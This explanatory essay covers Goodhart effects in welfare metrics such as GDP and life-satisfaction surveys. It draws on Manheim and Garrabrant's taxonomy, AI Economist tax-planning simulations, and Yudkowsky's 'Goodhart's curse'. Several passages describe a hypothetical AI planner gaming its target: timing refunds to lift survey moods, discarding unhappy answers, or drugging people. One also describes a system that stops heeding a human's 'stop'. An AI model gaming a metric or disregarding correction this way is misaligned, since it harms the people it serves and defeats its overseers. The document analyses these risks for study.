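# Goodhart effects in social welfare metrics under a more powerful planner

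## Welfare metrics and the four ways they fail as targets

A welfare metric is a measurable quantity that stands in for how well people's lives go. Governments use several, including gross domestic product (GDP), life expectancy, and average life satisfaction reported in surveys. Each is only a proxy for what a government ought to improve. Under ordinary conditions, it tends to rise when lives get better and fall when they get worse. Goodhart's law, named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, holds that such a link tends to break once somebody turns the proxy into a target. How it breaks, and how badly, depends partly on the planner, meaning whoever chooses policy by the metric, such as a finance ministry, a ruler or an AI system.

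### Three kinds of proxy

Income has the longest official history. In 1932 Senator Robert La Follette obtained a resolution directing the US Commerce Department to estimate national income. *The Evolution of U.S. National Income Accounting* (Bureau of Economic Analysis, 2020) recounts that La Follette wanted federal spending to pull the country out of the Depression, but officials lacked the data to decide where the money should go. The economist Simon Kuznets ran the study, which reached the Senate in January 1934. National income had fallen by more than half, according to *Disaggregating growth* (Boushey and Clemens, 2018), a policy report that urges the United States to publish, alongside GDP, figures on who receives the gains from growth.

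Kuznets wrote in the report itself that a nation's welfare could "scarcely be inferred from a measurement of national income as defined above" (quoted in the Center for Global Development's *Beyond GDP*). That definition left out a good deal. In extracts in Policy Research in Macroeconomics' *GDP*, he lists the unpaid work of family members first among the omissions and complains of readers who took a 30 percent fall in income for a 30 percent fall in welfare. The estimates also lacked data on who received the income. The omissions have lasted. Jakobsdóttir and Sturgeon (2026) point out in *Countries Need to Look Beyond GDP* that GDP rises when workers clean up an oil spill but not when a parent looks after a child.

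Composite indices are meant to fix this by combining several measures. The best known, the Human Development Index, dates from 1990 and merges life expectancy, schooling and income per head into one score. In life satisfaction surveys, people instead rate their life as a whole, usually from 0 to 10. Respondents weigh health against money themselves, so no statistician has to. But their answers can depend on their mood that afternoon, how they read the scale, and who is asking.

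The choice of proxy can reverse a verdict. Between 2010 and 2023 GDP per head grew by 25 percent in the United States and 17 percent in the European Union, while a wellbeing index from the European Commission's research service rose by 1.2 points in the United States and 9.5 in the EU. The comparison comes from Brosio and Giovannini (2026), in *Measuring the Right Things Reveals a Stronger Europe*. (One of the two helped to write the study behind the index, so they are not neutral about which number to prefer.)

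Giovannini also sat on the High-Level Expert Group on Beyond GDP, which the UN Secretary-General asked to propose something better. In May 2026 the group published *Counting What Counts* (2026), which contains a dashboard of 31 indicators. Five concern peace, human rights and the state of the planet. Fourteen describe people's present lives, and life satisfaction is one of these, alongside indicators such as healthy life expectancy, loneliness and household income. Six cover inequality and poverty, and the last six cover the stocks of natural, social and physical capital on which future welfare depends. Such long lists are not new. *Beyond GDP insights, UK headline measures of National Well-being* (2026) draws on 59 measures that Britain's Office for National Statistics publishes every year and seven headline measures that it publishes every quarter.

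A dashboard of indicators doesn't show whether a country is better off when one improves and another gets worse. The UN group therefore recommended reporting a small number of headline figures alongside GDP, but its members failed to agree on any. They offered two illustrations. One adjusts household income per head up or down depending on how the country's inequality compares with a fixed reference level. The other starts from that adjusted income and subtracts a penalty for each further dimension, such as health or air quality, in which the country falls short of a benchmark.

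The disagreement was hard to avoid, because any such figure needs weights, and weights are judgments about what matters. Even combining income with inequality requires somebody to decide how much extra income would make up for a given increase in inequality. Statisticians can derive the weights from the data, for instance by finding the combination that captures most of the variation between countries, but this only hides the value judgments. They can weight everything equally, as the Human Development Index does. The group called this transparent and "essentially arbitrary", since nothing justifies treating one standardized unit of health as worth exactly one of education. They can ask experts or the public, but the results depend on how they put the question and whom they ask. Or they can estimate how strongly health, income and the rest each predict people's life satisfaction and use those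 strengths as the weights, but then any flaws in reported life satisfaction carry over into the index.

A planner cannot maximize 31 numbers at once, because most policies raise some and lower others. A dashboard may therefore serve as a safeguard against Goodhart effects, but an instruction to maximize needs a single number.

### Goodhart's remark and Campbell's law

In the early 1970s central banks began to target the quantity of money to control inflation. Each chose the measure of money that had so far kept the most stable relation to national income. By 1975 many of these relations had broken down. The oil shock and a property boom and bust would account for some of this, but Goodhart, then an economist at the Bank of England, was struck that the breakdown looked worst for the measures the banks had chosen as targets. He tells the story in *Goodhart's law*, an account reposted in 2018.

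Goodhart stated it as a law at a conference in Sydney that year. He said that any "observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it ...". He meant it as a "humorous, throwaway line" and based it on a limited set of observations, with no theory behind it. The best-known version, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", is a 1997 restatement by the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern. Goodhart gives two reasons why the law should hold. People affected by a target change their behaviour to meet it. The authorities who set the target also want to show success, so they may ignore others' manipulation of the figures.

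The American psychologist Donald Campbell reached a similar conclusion in the same decade from his work evaluating social programmes. Campbell's law holds that the more people use a quantitative social indicator to make decisions, "the more subject it will be to corruption pressures" and the more it will tend to "distort and corrupt the social processes it is intended to monitor". His examples included police departments whose superiors judged them by the share of crimes they solved. Some officers recorded complaints only after solving them, which falsified the figure. Some burglars got lighter sentences for confessing to additional burglaries, possibly ones they had not committed, which damaged the justice system.

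Kuznets's complaint differs from both laws. GDP would omit child care even if no government had ever tried to raise GDP, so the omission is a flaw in the proxy. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) reserves "Goodhart effect" for cases in which optimization itself makes the statistical relation between the goal and the proxy collapse. The paper extends a scheme from Garrabrant's post *Goodhart Taxonomy* (2017), which distinguishes four mechanisms. The post illustrates all four with basketball, where height is a proxy for skill because tall people play better on average.

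- Regressional: a random seven-footer is probably not as good as the best player, who in Garrabrant's example is 6′3″.
- Extremal: the tallest man on record, at 8′11″, needed leg braces to walk.
- Causal: somebody who wants to be taller takes up basketball.
- Adversarial: players who know that scouts look at height lie about theirs.

Researchers still use the scheme, for example in *A Vocabulary for Multi-Agent Automated Research Systems* (2026), a paper on teams of AI agents that do research.

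### When the planner only chooses

In the formal version, each possible state of the world has a value G, which is how good it really is, and a value M, which is its score on the metric. The planner cannot see G. It sets a threshold c and accepts only states in which M is at least c; a higher threshold means greater optimization pressure. At this stage the planner only picks among states that already exist or might come about anyway. Manheim and Garrabrant call this selection, and it is enough by itself to produce the regressional and extremal variants.

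Suppose a government tells a planner to maximize average reported life satisfaction. Each of 200 districts tries a different policy for a year, a sample of residents in each district then rate their lives from 0 to 10 in a survey, and the planner looks for the highest average.

The regressional failure comes from luck. In the simple model, M = G + noise, where the noise is normally distributed. A very high score usually reflects both a good policy and a lucky error, so the winner's true value is predictably lower than its score. Suppose the policies' true effects vary between districts with a standard deviation of 0.2 points, and the survey error has the same standard deviation. The best of 200 scores will then be about 0.8 points above the average district. On average, half of that lead is error, so if the planner announces a gain of 0.8, it will probably deliver closer to 0.4.

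Manheim and Garrabrant call this the most fundamental of the effects, and unavoidable with any inexact metric. It is also mild. Garrabrant advises anyone who faces only this problem to keep choosing the top scorer, since it is still the best bet, and to find out how good it really is with a second measurement that has independent error, which in the example means surveying the winning district again. The advice is safe when the noise is normally distributed, but according to *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025), selection can stop helping, or do harm, when very large errors are common enough.

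In extremal failure, the high score is real and not a result of luck, but it occurs under conditions where a high score means something different from usual. Manheim and Garrabrant divide this failure into two types.

In *model insufficiency*, the planner has learned a simplified relation that roughly holds for the cases it has seen. In the paper's notation, M = G(s) + G′(s), where s is the state and G′(s) can be read as the simplification's error. This error is small in familiar states but may be large elsewhere, much as a straight line can fit a short stretch of a curve. Suppose people's ratings depend on both their circumstances and what they expect from life. Expectations hardly differ across the 200 districts, so the planner leaves them out. It then widens its search and finds a remote settlement with an average rating of 9.7. The metric makes this settlement the place to copy, even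 though nobody there has seen a doctor or a school and people compare themselves only with their neighbours.

In a *change of regime*, the relation between G and M actually changes at some level a of M. G equals M plus one constant below a, and M plus a different constant above it. Manheim and Garrabrant give the example of a wind gauge that reads too low once the wind exceeds what the gauge was designed for. The top of the satisfaction scale is somewhat similar. Somebody who already answers 10 cannot answer 11, so the metric stops registering improvements in the lives of people at the ceiling.

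Garrabrant argues that a strong correlation between M and G is not enough to protect the planner. States with extremely high scores are rare, so they can be terrible without much affecting a correlation that the planner estimates from ordinary states. He also gives a geometric argument. Suppose the metric is on one axis and the goal on the other, with the average at the centre. The points form a cloud with a clear upward tilt, and a large circle around the centre marks the limit of what is physically possible. The planner draws points at random and keeps the one with the highest metric. At first, drawing more points improves both the metric and the goal. With enough draws, however, the search reaches the edge of the circle, and the result then depends on the boundary rather than the correlation. The point on the circle with the highest metric has only an average value for the goal. Without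 the circle, if the metric and the goal are an ordinary pair of correlated normal variables, the extremal effect vanishes and only the regressional one remains.

### When the planner acts

Real planners intervene as well as select, and an intervention can break the relation between metric and goal that made the metric useful. Manheim and Garrabrant compare this to placing windmills according to a map of wind speeds, which stops being accurate once enough windmills are built in one place. Garrabrant distinguishes causal Goodhart from the other three types by its need for intervention, since it disappears when the planner merely samples a world in which the metric happens to be high. Public policy usually combines selection and intervention, as when a planner selects the best of 200 finished trials and then intervenes by rolling it out across the country.

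The three forms of causal Goodhart differ in where the planner intervenes.

The planner may act on a *shared cause* of the metric and the goal. Chronic pain makes lives worse and also lowers the ratings people give, so the planner pays for treatment until hardly anyone goes without. Lives and average ratings both improve, and this is hardly a failure yet. But pain was one reason ratings and welfare moved together, and the remaining differences in ratings between districts now depend more on temperament and local habits of answering. If the planner chooses by ratings again, it will gain less welfare than it did the first time. In Manheim and Garrabrant's version, a teacher trains pupils in general test-taking skills, and their scores on two different tests then correlate less than before.

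The planner may act on an *intermediary*, a step on the path from the goal to the metric. A good life tends to put people in a good mood, and a good mood tends to produce a high rating. If the planner times the annual tax refund to arrive in the week of the survey, moods and ratings rise, but lives stay much the same. In the formal model, setting the intermediary to a fixed value makes the metric independent of the goal.

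The planner may instead set the metric directly, which Manheim and Garrabrant call *metric manipulation*. Their example is a teacher who changes the grades. Similarly, a planner could order the statistical office to add a point to every survey answer.

Whether a planner would do any of this seems to depend on whether it wants the goal or has only been told to improve the metric. Garrabrant thought that people often avoid the naive version, and most of the examples he could think of sounded silly, such as eating caviar to become rich. This seems right for people who actually want the goal, since someone who knows that caviar doesn't cause wealth has no reason to eat it to get rich. Manheim and Garrabrant likewise trace such effects to a poor understanding of causes or a lack of foresight, though they also note that the relation between metric and goal can break without any uncertainty or misunderstanding.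 A planner whose instructions mention only the metric is in a different position. When it moves the tax refund, it understands the causes and is following its instructions.

### When other people know the metric

Unlike the failures described so far, which involve only the planner, adversarial Goodhart occurs when other agents pursuing their own aims make the relation between the metric and welfare collapse.

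In *adversarial misalignment*, another agent knows which metric the planner will use and prepares for it, though the planner offers no reward. In Manheim and Garrabrant's model of this, which they name after Campbell, the planner's metric is its goal plus something extraneous, M = G + X. The other agent's goal may be unrelated to G, and it selects by a metric equal to its own goal multiplied by X.

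Suppose that X is the cheerfulness of the interviewers in a district, and that a contractor runs welfare programmes for profit. The contractor places its most profitable programmes where the interviewers are cheerful. The planner keeps the programmes with the highest ratings, which come disproportionately from those districts, so its selection keeps the contractor's most profitable programmes. The contractor's metric is a useful guide to its profit only among the programmes that the planner keeps. Across all districts, it would be useless. (The paper puts that correlation at zero, which strictly requires X to average zero.)

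*Cobra effects* arise when the planner does offer a reward. The name comes from a story, perhaps untrue, about British officials in colonial India who paid for dead cobras until people started breeding them. In the model, the agent's new goal is its old goal plus the planner's metric. For example, if the planner pays each mayor a bonus based on the district's average rating, a mayor might move the survey to the day after the town festival. The survey date affects the ratings, but the planner treated it as fixed. This is the normal form of the effect. In the non-causal form, the agent only selects which results to submit. A mayor might try twenty small programmes and submit the one with the best result, which increases the share of luck in every score that reaches the planner.

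### Objections to the scheme

*Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”*, a critical post on the original scheme, argues that the regressional variant is not Goodhart's law at all. If taller players are better on average at every height, then height was a decent but imperfect guide before anyone selected by it, and it is no worse a guide at the top, so no regularity has collapsed. It is unsurprising that people who cannot measure something perfectly cannot optimize it perfectly, and the critic would prefer to count as Goodhart effects only failures beyond that unavoidable loss.

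This is a correct reading of Goodhart's sentence, and Manheim and Garrabrant more or less grant it in a footnote, where they concede that their categories do not match what the original laws described. Garrabrant himself considers the adversarial variant the main mechanism behind Goodhart's law, which fits Goodhart's account of people changing their behaviour to meet a target. Keeping the regressional variant on the list is still useful in practice, because choosing by an imperfect metric always produces some shortfall, and a government that does not know how large a shortfall to expect from luck cannot tell whether anything worse has happened.

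The critic's other complaint is that "adversarial" covers too much. Executives who inflate earnings to collect a bonus and an agent that corrupts the reports its principal relies on may or may not belong together, and the label does not help anybody decide. Manheim, in a reply to the post, agreed that this category was less clear than the others and needed further work. He also described a later result of his, that every failure involving several agents is really one of the single-agent failures, with misaligned goals or poor coordination as its cause. This suggests a way to live with the breadth of the term. The first three variants describe how a metric comes apart from its goal, and "adversarial" describes who brings that about. The mayor with the festival is acting on an intermediary, just as the planner with the tax refund is; the difference is whose interests it serves. (The critic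 had a third worry, that three of the categories have statistical definitions and the fourth is about agents, but largely gave it up on the ground that no single formalism seems to fit.)

One event can belong to two of these categories, but they are worth distinguishing because they call for different remedies. Surveying the winning district again will expose a lucky result but won't correct a doctored questionnaire.

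### Capability and control

Manheim and Garrabrant write that the importance of Goodhart effects depends on how much power is used to optimize the proxy, and that AI therefore makes these effects especially pressing. "Power" in their sense covers two things, and a planner can have more of one than the other.

Capability is how well the planner predicts the effects of policies and how many policies it can search. Control is how far it can change the people the survey measures, their circumstances, and the measurement itself. An AI system that advises a ministry might compare a million policy packages and forecast each of them well, but be unable to change the questionnaire or the respondents. A ruler who understands economics poorly but can dismiss the head of the statistical office has little capability but a lot of control.

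In the example, the planner needs capability but no control to search beyond the 200 districts and find the settlement with the 9.7 average. Adding a point to every answer requires control and almost no capability. Timing the tax refund requires some of each, since the planner has to know that mood affects ratings and be able to change when the payment is made. Capability and control may well grow together, because a government that sees a system forecast well is likely to hand it more decisions. But they don't have to, since a government can let a very good forecaster advise on policy without giving it any say over the survey.

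## Three views of what a more powerful planner would do to a welfare metric

Economists and AI researchers disagree about whether a better planner makes a welfare metric safer or more dangerous to pursue. Many economists who design policy expect better knowledge to make the metric track the goal more closely, while some researchers on AI risk expect a stronger search to widen the gap between them. Public choice theorists, who assume that politicians are as self-interested as anyone else, think the damage begins once a government makes the metric official, however capable the planner is.

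### Losses that come from ignorance

Jan Tinbergen, who became the first director of the Dutch Central Planning Bureau in 1945, gave economic planning its standard form. A government has targets, such as a level of employment and a rate of inflation, and instruments, such as public spending and tax rates. Linear equations connect them. In the simplest notation y = Ax, where x lists the settings of the instruments, y lists the resulting values of the targets, and A holds coefficients for how far each instrument moves each target. The planner writes down the y it wants and solves for x. Tinbergen's rule is that it can hit its targets if it has as many independent instruments as independent targets. (Two instruments that both work only by raising total demand count as one.)

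A planner that relies on a wrong coefficient will miss its target. If it believes that each extra billion of spending creates 20,000 jobs, it will spend five billion to create 100,000. If the true figure is 16,000, it will get only 80,000. A better estimate reduces the error, and nothing in the theory makes the error grow with the planner's skill. When a reviewer objected that such coefficients were unreliable, Tinbergen granted in *Over de theorie der economische politiek* that they were not very reliable, but asked how the alternative methods compared. That is a fair reply, since a government without a model still has to guess how its policies will work.

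Tinbergen's method leaves the choice of targets open, and the British economist Richard Layard would choose happiness. In *The Greatest Happiness Principle*, he calls a society good if people are as happy as possible and as few as possible are miserable. He thinks this belief was always right, but that governments knew too little about the causes of happiness to act on it until thirty years of research changed that. According to a profile by the IMF (2015), he presents the idea as a revival of Jeremy Bentham and Adam Smith.

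Layard's main evidence is that income has failed as a proxy for happiness. Purchasing power in the West rose massively over fifty years, but according to Layard's *Happiness and Public Policy*, people became no happier, partly because a person's happiness falls when other people's incomes rise. In Goodhart's terms, income looks like a good proxy because richer people report happier lives than their poorer neighbours, but some of that advantage comes from comparison and disappears when a government raises everybody's income at once. Layard proposes measuring happiness itself. People's reports of happiness cannot be mostly noise if, as he argues in an interview with the podcast Social Science Bites (2020), they predict how long people live, how productive they are at work and whether they re-elect their government.

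Tinbergen's equations come from past data, so they may fail when a policy change alters people's behaviour. Economists call this the Lucas critique. In *The AI Economist*, Zheng, Trott and colleagues (2022) tried to avoid this problem by simulating the people as well. Their planner and workers are neural networks that learn by trying actions and shifting towards those that bring more reward. Four or ten workers move around a grid, collect wood and stone, trade them, and build houses for coins. Some earn more per house than others, and all of them want more money after tax and less labour. The planner can see trades but not skills. It sets the tax rate for each income bracket once a year for ten simulated years, and the revenue goes back to the workers in equal shares. Because both sides learn together, the planner encounters the workers' responses during training.

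The researchers trained planners on two different welfare functions. One averages the workers' utilities and gives low earners more weight; the other multiplies equality by productivity. They compared the results with a formula by the economist Emmanuel Saez, which sets the tax rate on the next unit of income at

(1 − g) / (1 − g + a·e),

where g is the weight the welfare function gives to people above that income, a describes how quickly high incomes thin out, and e is the elasticity, or how strongly income responds to tax. In a one-step economy that met the formula's assumptions, the planner learned practically the same taxes. In the grid world with four workers, it beat the formula by more than 8 percent on weighted utility and more than 12 percent on equality times productivity. With ten workers the gains were about 2 and 8.6 percent. The formula had every advantage here, because the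 researchers had searched for the elasticity that suited it best.

The formula did worse because it treats each worker's response as independent of the others'. In the simulation, a higher rate on the second-highest bracket made the best builder buy less wood and stone. This cut the incomes of the two least skilled workers, even though they never earned enough to pay that rate. A standard regression put the elasticity at about 0.87, but the formula worked best with a value near 3. With g = 0 and a = 2, for example, raising the elasticity from 0.87 to 3 lowers the recommended rate from 36 percent to 14 percent. A planner with more computing power recovered some of the welfare lost to the formula's wrong model, which is what Tinbergen's successors would hope happens in general.

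The gain was smaller with human participants. The project's first paper, *The AI Economist* (2020), reported a trade-off between equality and productivity 16 percent better than the baselines in simulation. When paid participants recruited online worked under an AI-designed tax, the trade-off was similar to that under Saez's formula, although weighted welfare was higher. Tacchetti, Koster and colleagues (2025), in a review of the field called *Deep mechanism design*, point out that the original planner chose rates that few governments would consider, above 50 percent at every income level and up to 80 percent on lower incomes.

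Later projects use language models. *LLM Economist* (Karten, Li and colleagues, 2025) had one model set taxes while copies of it played 100 workers, with incomes, occupations and opinions partly based on US census data. The abstract reports an improvement on Saez's solutions, but in the detailed comparison of tax schedules, a tuned Saez schedule raised welfare by 114 percent relative to US federal rates, while the language model's taxes raised it by 93 percent. The Saez schedule had an advantage, because the researchers found it by adjusting the language model's own solution. The planner was also a small model, with 8 billion parameters, so the result is weak evidence of what a current system could do. *TaxAgent* (2025) reports that its language-model planner beat Saez's formula in its own simulation. In *Social World Model-Augmented Mechanism Design Policy Learning* (2025), a planner with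 a learned model of four workers did better on equality times productivity than two rival learning methods. *Social Welfare Function Leaderboard* (2025), a benchmark, gives language models a broader role, as the sovereign who distributes welfare in a simulated community.

The most encouraging result with real people comes from a simpler game, described in a review by Tacchetti and colleagues. Four players receive coins and decide how many to put into a common pool, which grows before a planner shares it out. One player gets 10 coins a round and the others may get as few as 2. The researchers used the players' own votes as the planner's metric. They trained an AI planner to win votes from simulated players who imitated earlier human ones, then tried its rule on new people. The planner learned to reward players for the share of their coins they gave, not the amount, and to return almost nothing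 to those who gave little. Its success in simulation carried over to the new people, with whom its rule won more votes than the researchers' own rules and more than human participants who took the planner's role.

But these simulations could not have revealed the most worrying kind of Goodhart effect, because in them the welfare function is the goal. A simulated worker has no life that could go badly while its utility score goes up. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) adds that the AI Economist's ranking of taxes depends on the chosen welfare function and on workers being limited to the actions the programmers gave them. The ranking does change with the function, since US federal rates always did worse than Saez's formula on weighted utility but often did better on equality times productivity. The experiments are good evidence that a more capable planner gets closer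 to the function it is given, even when people adapt, but they do not test whether that function is the right one.

### What a stronger search finds

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher on AI risk, expects any error in the function to do more harm as the planner improves, an effect he named Goodhart's curse. The Arbital article *Goodhart's Curse* starts from the problem of the lucky winner, as with the best of 200 districts, and adds that a search favours the options the planner knows least about. Suppose five policies are each worth $10, and the planner's estimates of their value have a standard deviation of $2. Five others are each worth −$20, and the estimates for these have a standard deviation of $100. If the errors are normally distributed, a planner that picks the highest estimate will choose one of the bad policies about nine times in ten.

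Better data would correct errors in the machine's estimate of its target, but Yudkowsky's more distinctive claim concerns errors in the target itself. The article separates three quantities: V is what people truly value, T is the formal target they gave the machine, and U is the machine's current estimate of T. As the machine learns, U approaches T, but the distance between T and V doesn't change. A planner told to maximize average reported life satisfaction will learn more accurately what raises the reports, but its target will still be the reports. The AI Economist's achievements were all in narrowing the gap between U and T.

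A planner's uncertainty can even protect people for a while, by keeping it away from outcomes where an error in its target would matter. In the article's example, designers define human values by reference to human brains but get the definition wrong. An early system has little information about brains, so it treats a person shouting "stop" as evidence about its target and avoids what it is unsure of. A later system scans a brain and calculates that feeding people heroin would meet the target as defined. The shouting then gives it no new information about the target.

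According to the article, even a neutral search for very high scores, with no hostile intent, will tend to end at outcomes where the score overstates the value, and a wider search has more such outcomes to find. Early success is weak evidence that a metric will keep matching the goal, because the two agree at modest effort. A machine that maximizes smiles could begin by making people happy, which does produce more smiles than doing nothing, and an observer would have no reason to worry. But this would produce perhaps one in 10³⁰ of the smiles the machine could produce by filling space with molecule-sized smiley faces.

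It is much less clear how often real metrics behave like this. The article acknowledges that nobody had yet convincingly set out the exact conditions for the curse, and it accepts Garrabrant's exception for correlated normal variables. Later theorems have supplied some of these conditions. The smile example also assumes a planner that can rearrange matter at will, while a finance ministry has only a few policy tools.

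In *Non-Adversarial Goodhart and AI Risks*, a follow-up to his paper with Garrabrant, Manheim reaches a similar worry by asking what goes wrong even without other people's scheming. He regards regressional and extremal failures as over-optimization mistakes that careful designers should be able to avoid, for instance by checking results from outside before the system moves into unfamiliar conditions. Causal failures worry him more, because even randomized trials do not reveal the whole causal structure unless they test every combination of interventions, and twenty yes-or-no policies make more than a million combinations. He concludes that getting causes right inherently requires a lot of data and computation, and that "building AI won't fix that".

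Manheim mentions the campaign in China to protect crops by killing birds. The birds ate grain, but they also ate other pests, which the planners overlooked. He expects AI systems to make this kind of error after deployment and not in tests, because the people who build a test world specify all of its causes. The AI Economist's grid of wood and stone is one such test world.

Manheim agrees with Tinbergen that the problem is ignorance, but they disagree about how fast a planner can overcome it. Manheim's claim that discovering causes is computationally hard is shaky. When a commenter asked in what sense it is hard, he replied that complexity theory was not his field and that he might be wrong. He also allowed that a system might recognize where it does not understand the causes and take extra care there. The point about data seems stronger to me than the point about computation, because no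 government can run a million national experiments, however fast its computers are.

### An index that everybody knows about

Bruno Frey, Alois Stutzer and Jana Gallus work in happiness research but object to happiness policy. They accept that people who report high life satisfaction smile more, live longer and are less likely to kill themselves, and that chance influences on the answers, such as the weather, cancel out in a large sample. In *The use of happiness research for public policy*, Frey and Stutzer (2011) recommend using the data to price things that have no market. For example, an economist can value quiet near an airport by estimating how much noise lowers satisfaction and how much income raises it. The ratio gives the monetary cost of the noise. Frey and Stutzer say respondents have no reason to distort their answers as long as the survey is not linked to a specific policy goal.

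Frey and Gallus (2013), in *Subjective Well-Being and Policy*, conclude that once a government promises to maximize a national happiness index, the index stops reflecting people's true happiness, even if it was accurate before.

One way a welfare metric can be distorted is through citizens misreporting their own well-being. A left-wing voter can punish a right-wing government by reporting a worse life than she has, and a supporter of that government can help it by reporting a better one. If regional grants depend on the figures, everyone in a region gains by claiming to be unhappy. There is no penalty for lying, and nobody can check the answers. Frey and Gallus do not claim to know whether the average will rise or fall, since that depends on how many people exaggerate in each direction.

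The other reason is the government, which wants to be re-elected. Frey and Gallus (2013), in *Political economy of happiness*, go through its options in order, from desirable to dubious to illegitimate. The desirable ones are real improvements, such as lower unemployment, better schools and an end to subsidies for long commutes. So their argument allows that an official index would sometimes make governments do good things. The rest of the list, with a few additions from their other papers, covers every stage of the measurement:

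- Before the survey, the government can use the media to improve the public mood.
- It can put the questions about happiness before those about politics, because the reverse order lowers the answers, and hold the survey in spring or on Valentine's Day.
- It can leave out prisoners, immigrants and the mentally ill, and count tourists.
- Interviewers can chase people who failed to reply in prosperous areas and forget about those in social housing.
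- Statisticians can discard very unhappy answers as insincere, change the weights of the components, or simply invent replies.
- If the index still looks bad, the government can announce a better one, based on time spent in unpleasant moods, say, or on brain scans or blood pressure.

They add an extreme case, a pill that makes people feel happier, which the government hands out for political gain.

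The evidence that governments would manipulate a happiness index comes from other statistics. During the 1980s, British governments repeatedly changed how they counted unemployment, and a study that Frey and Stutzer quote found that all but one of the changes lowered the count. Argentina reported inflation of 9.7 percent when the real rate was reportedly close to 24 percent. Frey and Gallus acknowledge that little research exists on how common such manipulation is. They expect a happiness index to be more vulnerable to it than these figures, because voters would give the index all the attention they now divide among many indicators, and because outsiders would have no prices or payrolls to check it against. The first reason depends on voters judging a government by one number, which no country has yet tested.

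### The benevolent dictator

These arguments rest on a broader objection to happiness policy, and to the tradition of Bentham and Tinbergen in which Frey and Stutzer place it. They say it assumes a "benevolent dictator", a government both able and willing to pursue the people's happiness. Real politicians have no direct incentive to do so. They respond to elections, and will improve people's lives or just the figures, depending on which wins more votes. An adviser who works out the happiness-maximizing policy still has to get politicians to adopt it, which is the hardest step.

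The argument applies only partly to an AI planner, which need not want office, money or praise. A planner that aimed at people's welfare would have no motive to discard unhappy answers. But a planner told only to raise the index, like the one that moved the tax refund, has as much reason to discard them as a frightened minister. The people around the planner would also still have their own interests. In the 2021 preprint of *The AI Economist*, Zheng, Trott and colleagues warned that someone could manipulate a larger future version to increase inequality and hide this behind the results of an AI system.

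Citizens would still have reasons to misreport. Frey and Stutzer give the example of courts that compensate accident victims according to how slowly they recover their satisfaction with life. Every victim then has an incentive to claim a slow recovery, even if the judge is honest.

Two further objections in their paper do not depend on anybody's bad motives. First, people disagree about what a good life is, and therefore about which measure is right. Some would judge their lives by how they feel from moment to moment, others by calm reflection, and a few by how things will look from their deathbed. Some care more about faith or freedom than about happiness. Second, people adapt to many changes, including higher incomes and some disabilities. Materialists with high aspirations suffer a great deal from income tax. Whether a happiness-maximizing state should exempt them and tax people who adapt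 easily depends on whether adaptation ought to count, which the calculation cannot settle.

A planner of perfect goodwill and unlimited intelligence would face both questions. It could find out in detail what people think about them, but it would still need a rule for combining their views, and Frey and Stutzer want citizens to choose that rule. They call it a "burlesque of individual sovereignty" if citizens only report a score for somebody else to maximize. This objection is about who should decide, and it applies even if the metric never diverges from the goal. Their argument bears on Goodhart effects only through gaming by citizens, manipulation by a planner that takes its instructions literally, and a dispute over what the goal is.

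### Where the views conflict

All three views are consistent with the top-scoring policy usually doing less good than its score predicts. They differ on how large the errors in the scores are and how those errors change as the planner becomes more powerful. Better surveys reduce the error in each score, but a wider search includes more policies that could rank first because of error.

Layard and Yudkowsky disagree most sharply about extreme conditions. Layard's evidence comes from existing societies and ordinary lives, so it doesn't cover the untried options Yudkowsky is talking about. Both could be right about their own range, in which case it matters how soon a planner with realistic powers would move from familiar options to untried ones.

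Another dispute is whether the planner would raise the index by improving people's lives or by changing how their welfare is measured. Layard learned what makes people happy from research on wellbeing, and governments have learned from the same research that the order of survey questions changes the answers. A planner that understands both will presumably use whichever method raises the index more easily, unless something prevents it.

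In Zheng and colleagues' simulation, workers learned to game the tax system to reduce their taxes, and the planner still came out ahead. But those workers could not hide income, lie in a survey or lobby the planner's designers. Tacchetti and colleagues warn that people who know an AI planner is learning from their behaviour may try to influence the policy it chooses. It is unclear whether a more capable planner would be harder for such people to game, particularly if they have capable AI systems of their own.

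The three views also differ on whether the planner can change people. Tinbergen's planner adjusts spending and taxes but cannot change the wording of a survey or the wishes of the people who answer it. Without that restriction, the other two views reach nearly the same outcome, in which the planner drugs people to raise the metric. Frey and Gallus use the example of a happiness pill, and Yudkowsky uses heroin. Frey and Gallus attribute the outcome to a politician who wants votes, while Yudkowsky needs only a competent search and a slightly wrong definition to produce it.

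They also disagree about whether limits on the planner would work. Yudkowsky favours "mild optimization", which means not pushing the metric as far as it will go, but warns that a strong search could exploit any flaw in the definition of "mild". Manheim doubts that telling a system to keep its impact small will help with causal mistakes, because the system would predict its impact with the same faulty model. Frey and Stutzer hope that constitutional rules, such as one requiring an independent statistical office, will help, but concede that the rules' effectiveness "remains to be tested".

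## Measurement error: when choosing by the metric stops helping

In the 200-district example, half of the winner's lead was luck. A short calculation gives that fraction and also shows whether a wider search makes things worse.

Let M = G + error, where G and the error are independent, follow normal distributions and both average zero. For normal variables, the best prediction of G from M is a straight line through the averages, and its slope is the covariance of G and M divided by the variance of M. Because the error is unrelated to G, that covariance is simply the variance of G. The variance of M is the variance of G plus the variance of the error. So

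E[G | M = m] = m × var(G) / (var(G) + var(error)).

The fraction is always below 1, so the planner should shrink every score towards the average. If the errors vary as much as the true values do, as in the districts, the fraction is one half. The fraction doesn't depend on how many policies the planner has searched.

Suppose both standard deviations are 1. Scores then have a standard deviation of √2, or about 1.41. The highest of 100 draws from a normal distribution averages about 2.5 standard deviations above the mean, so the highest-scoring of 100 policies scores about 3.5 and is truly worth about 1.8. The highest-scoring of 10,000 scores about 5.4 and is worth about 2.7. The gap between score and true value grows from about 1.8 to 2.7, but people are better off than under the narrower search. The gains slow down, since the highest-scoring of a million policies is worth only about 3.4.

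### The optimizer's curse

Decision analysts call this disappointment the optimizer's curse, a name from Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*. They show that it arises even when every estimate is unbiased, meaning right on average over repeated measurements. In their simplest case, three options are all truly worth zero, and the estimates have a standard deviation of 1. The highest estimate averages 0.85, so a planner who believes it will be disappointed by 0.85 on average. With 30 such options the figure is about 2, according to a textbook passage quoted by Muehlhauser (2011), in *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It*.

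The optimizer's curse weakens when the options' true values differ, because the option chosen then tends to be the best one. But it weakens more slowly than Smith and Winkler first reported. Their 2007 correction raises the expected disappointment from 0.22 to 0.54 when the true values lie one standard deviation apart, and from 0.05 to 0.21 when they lie two apart.

A large disappointment does not necessarily mean the planner made a bad decision. If three options are all worth zero, no choice is worse than another, and the error affects only the planner's forecast.

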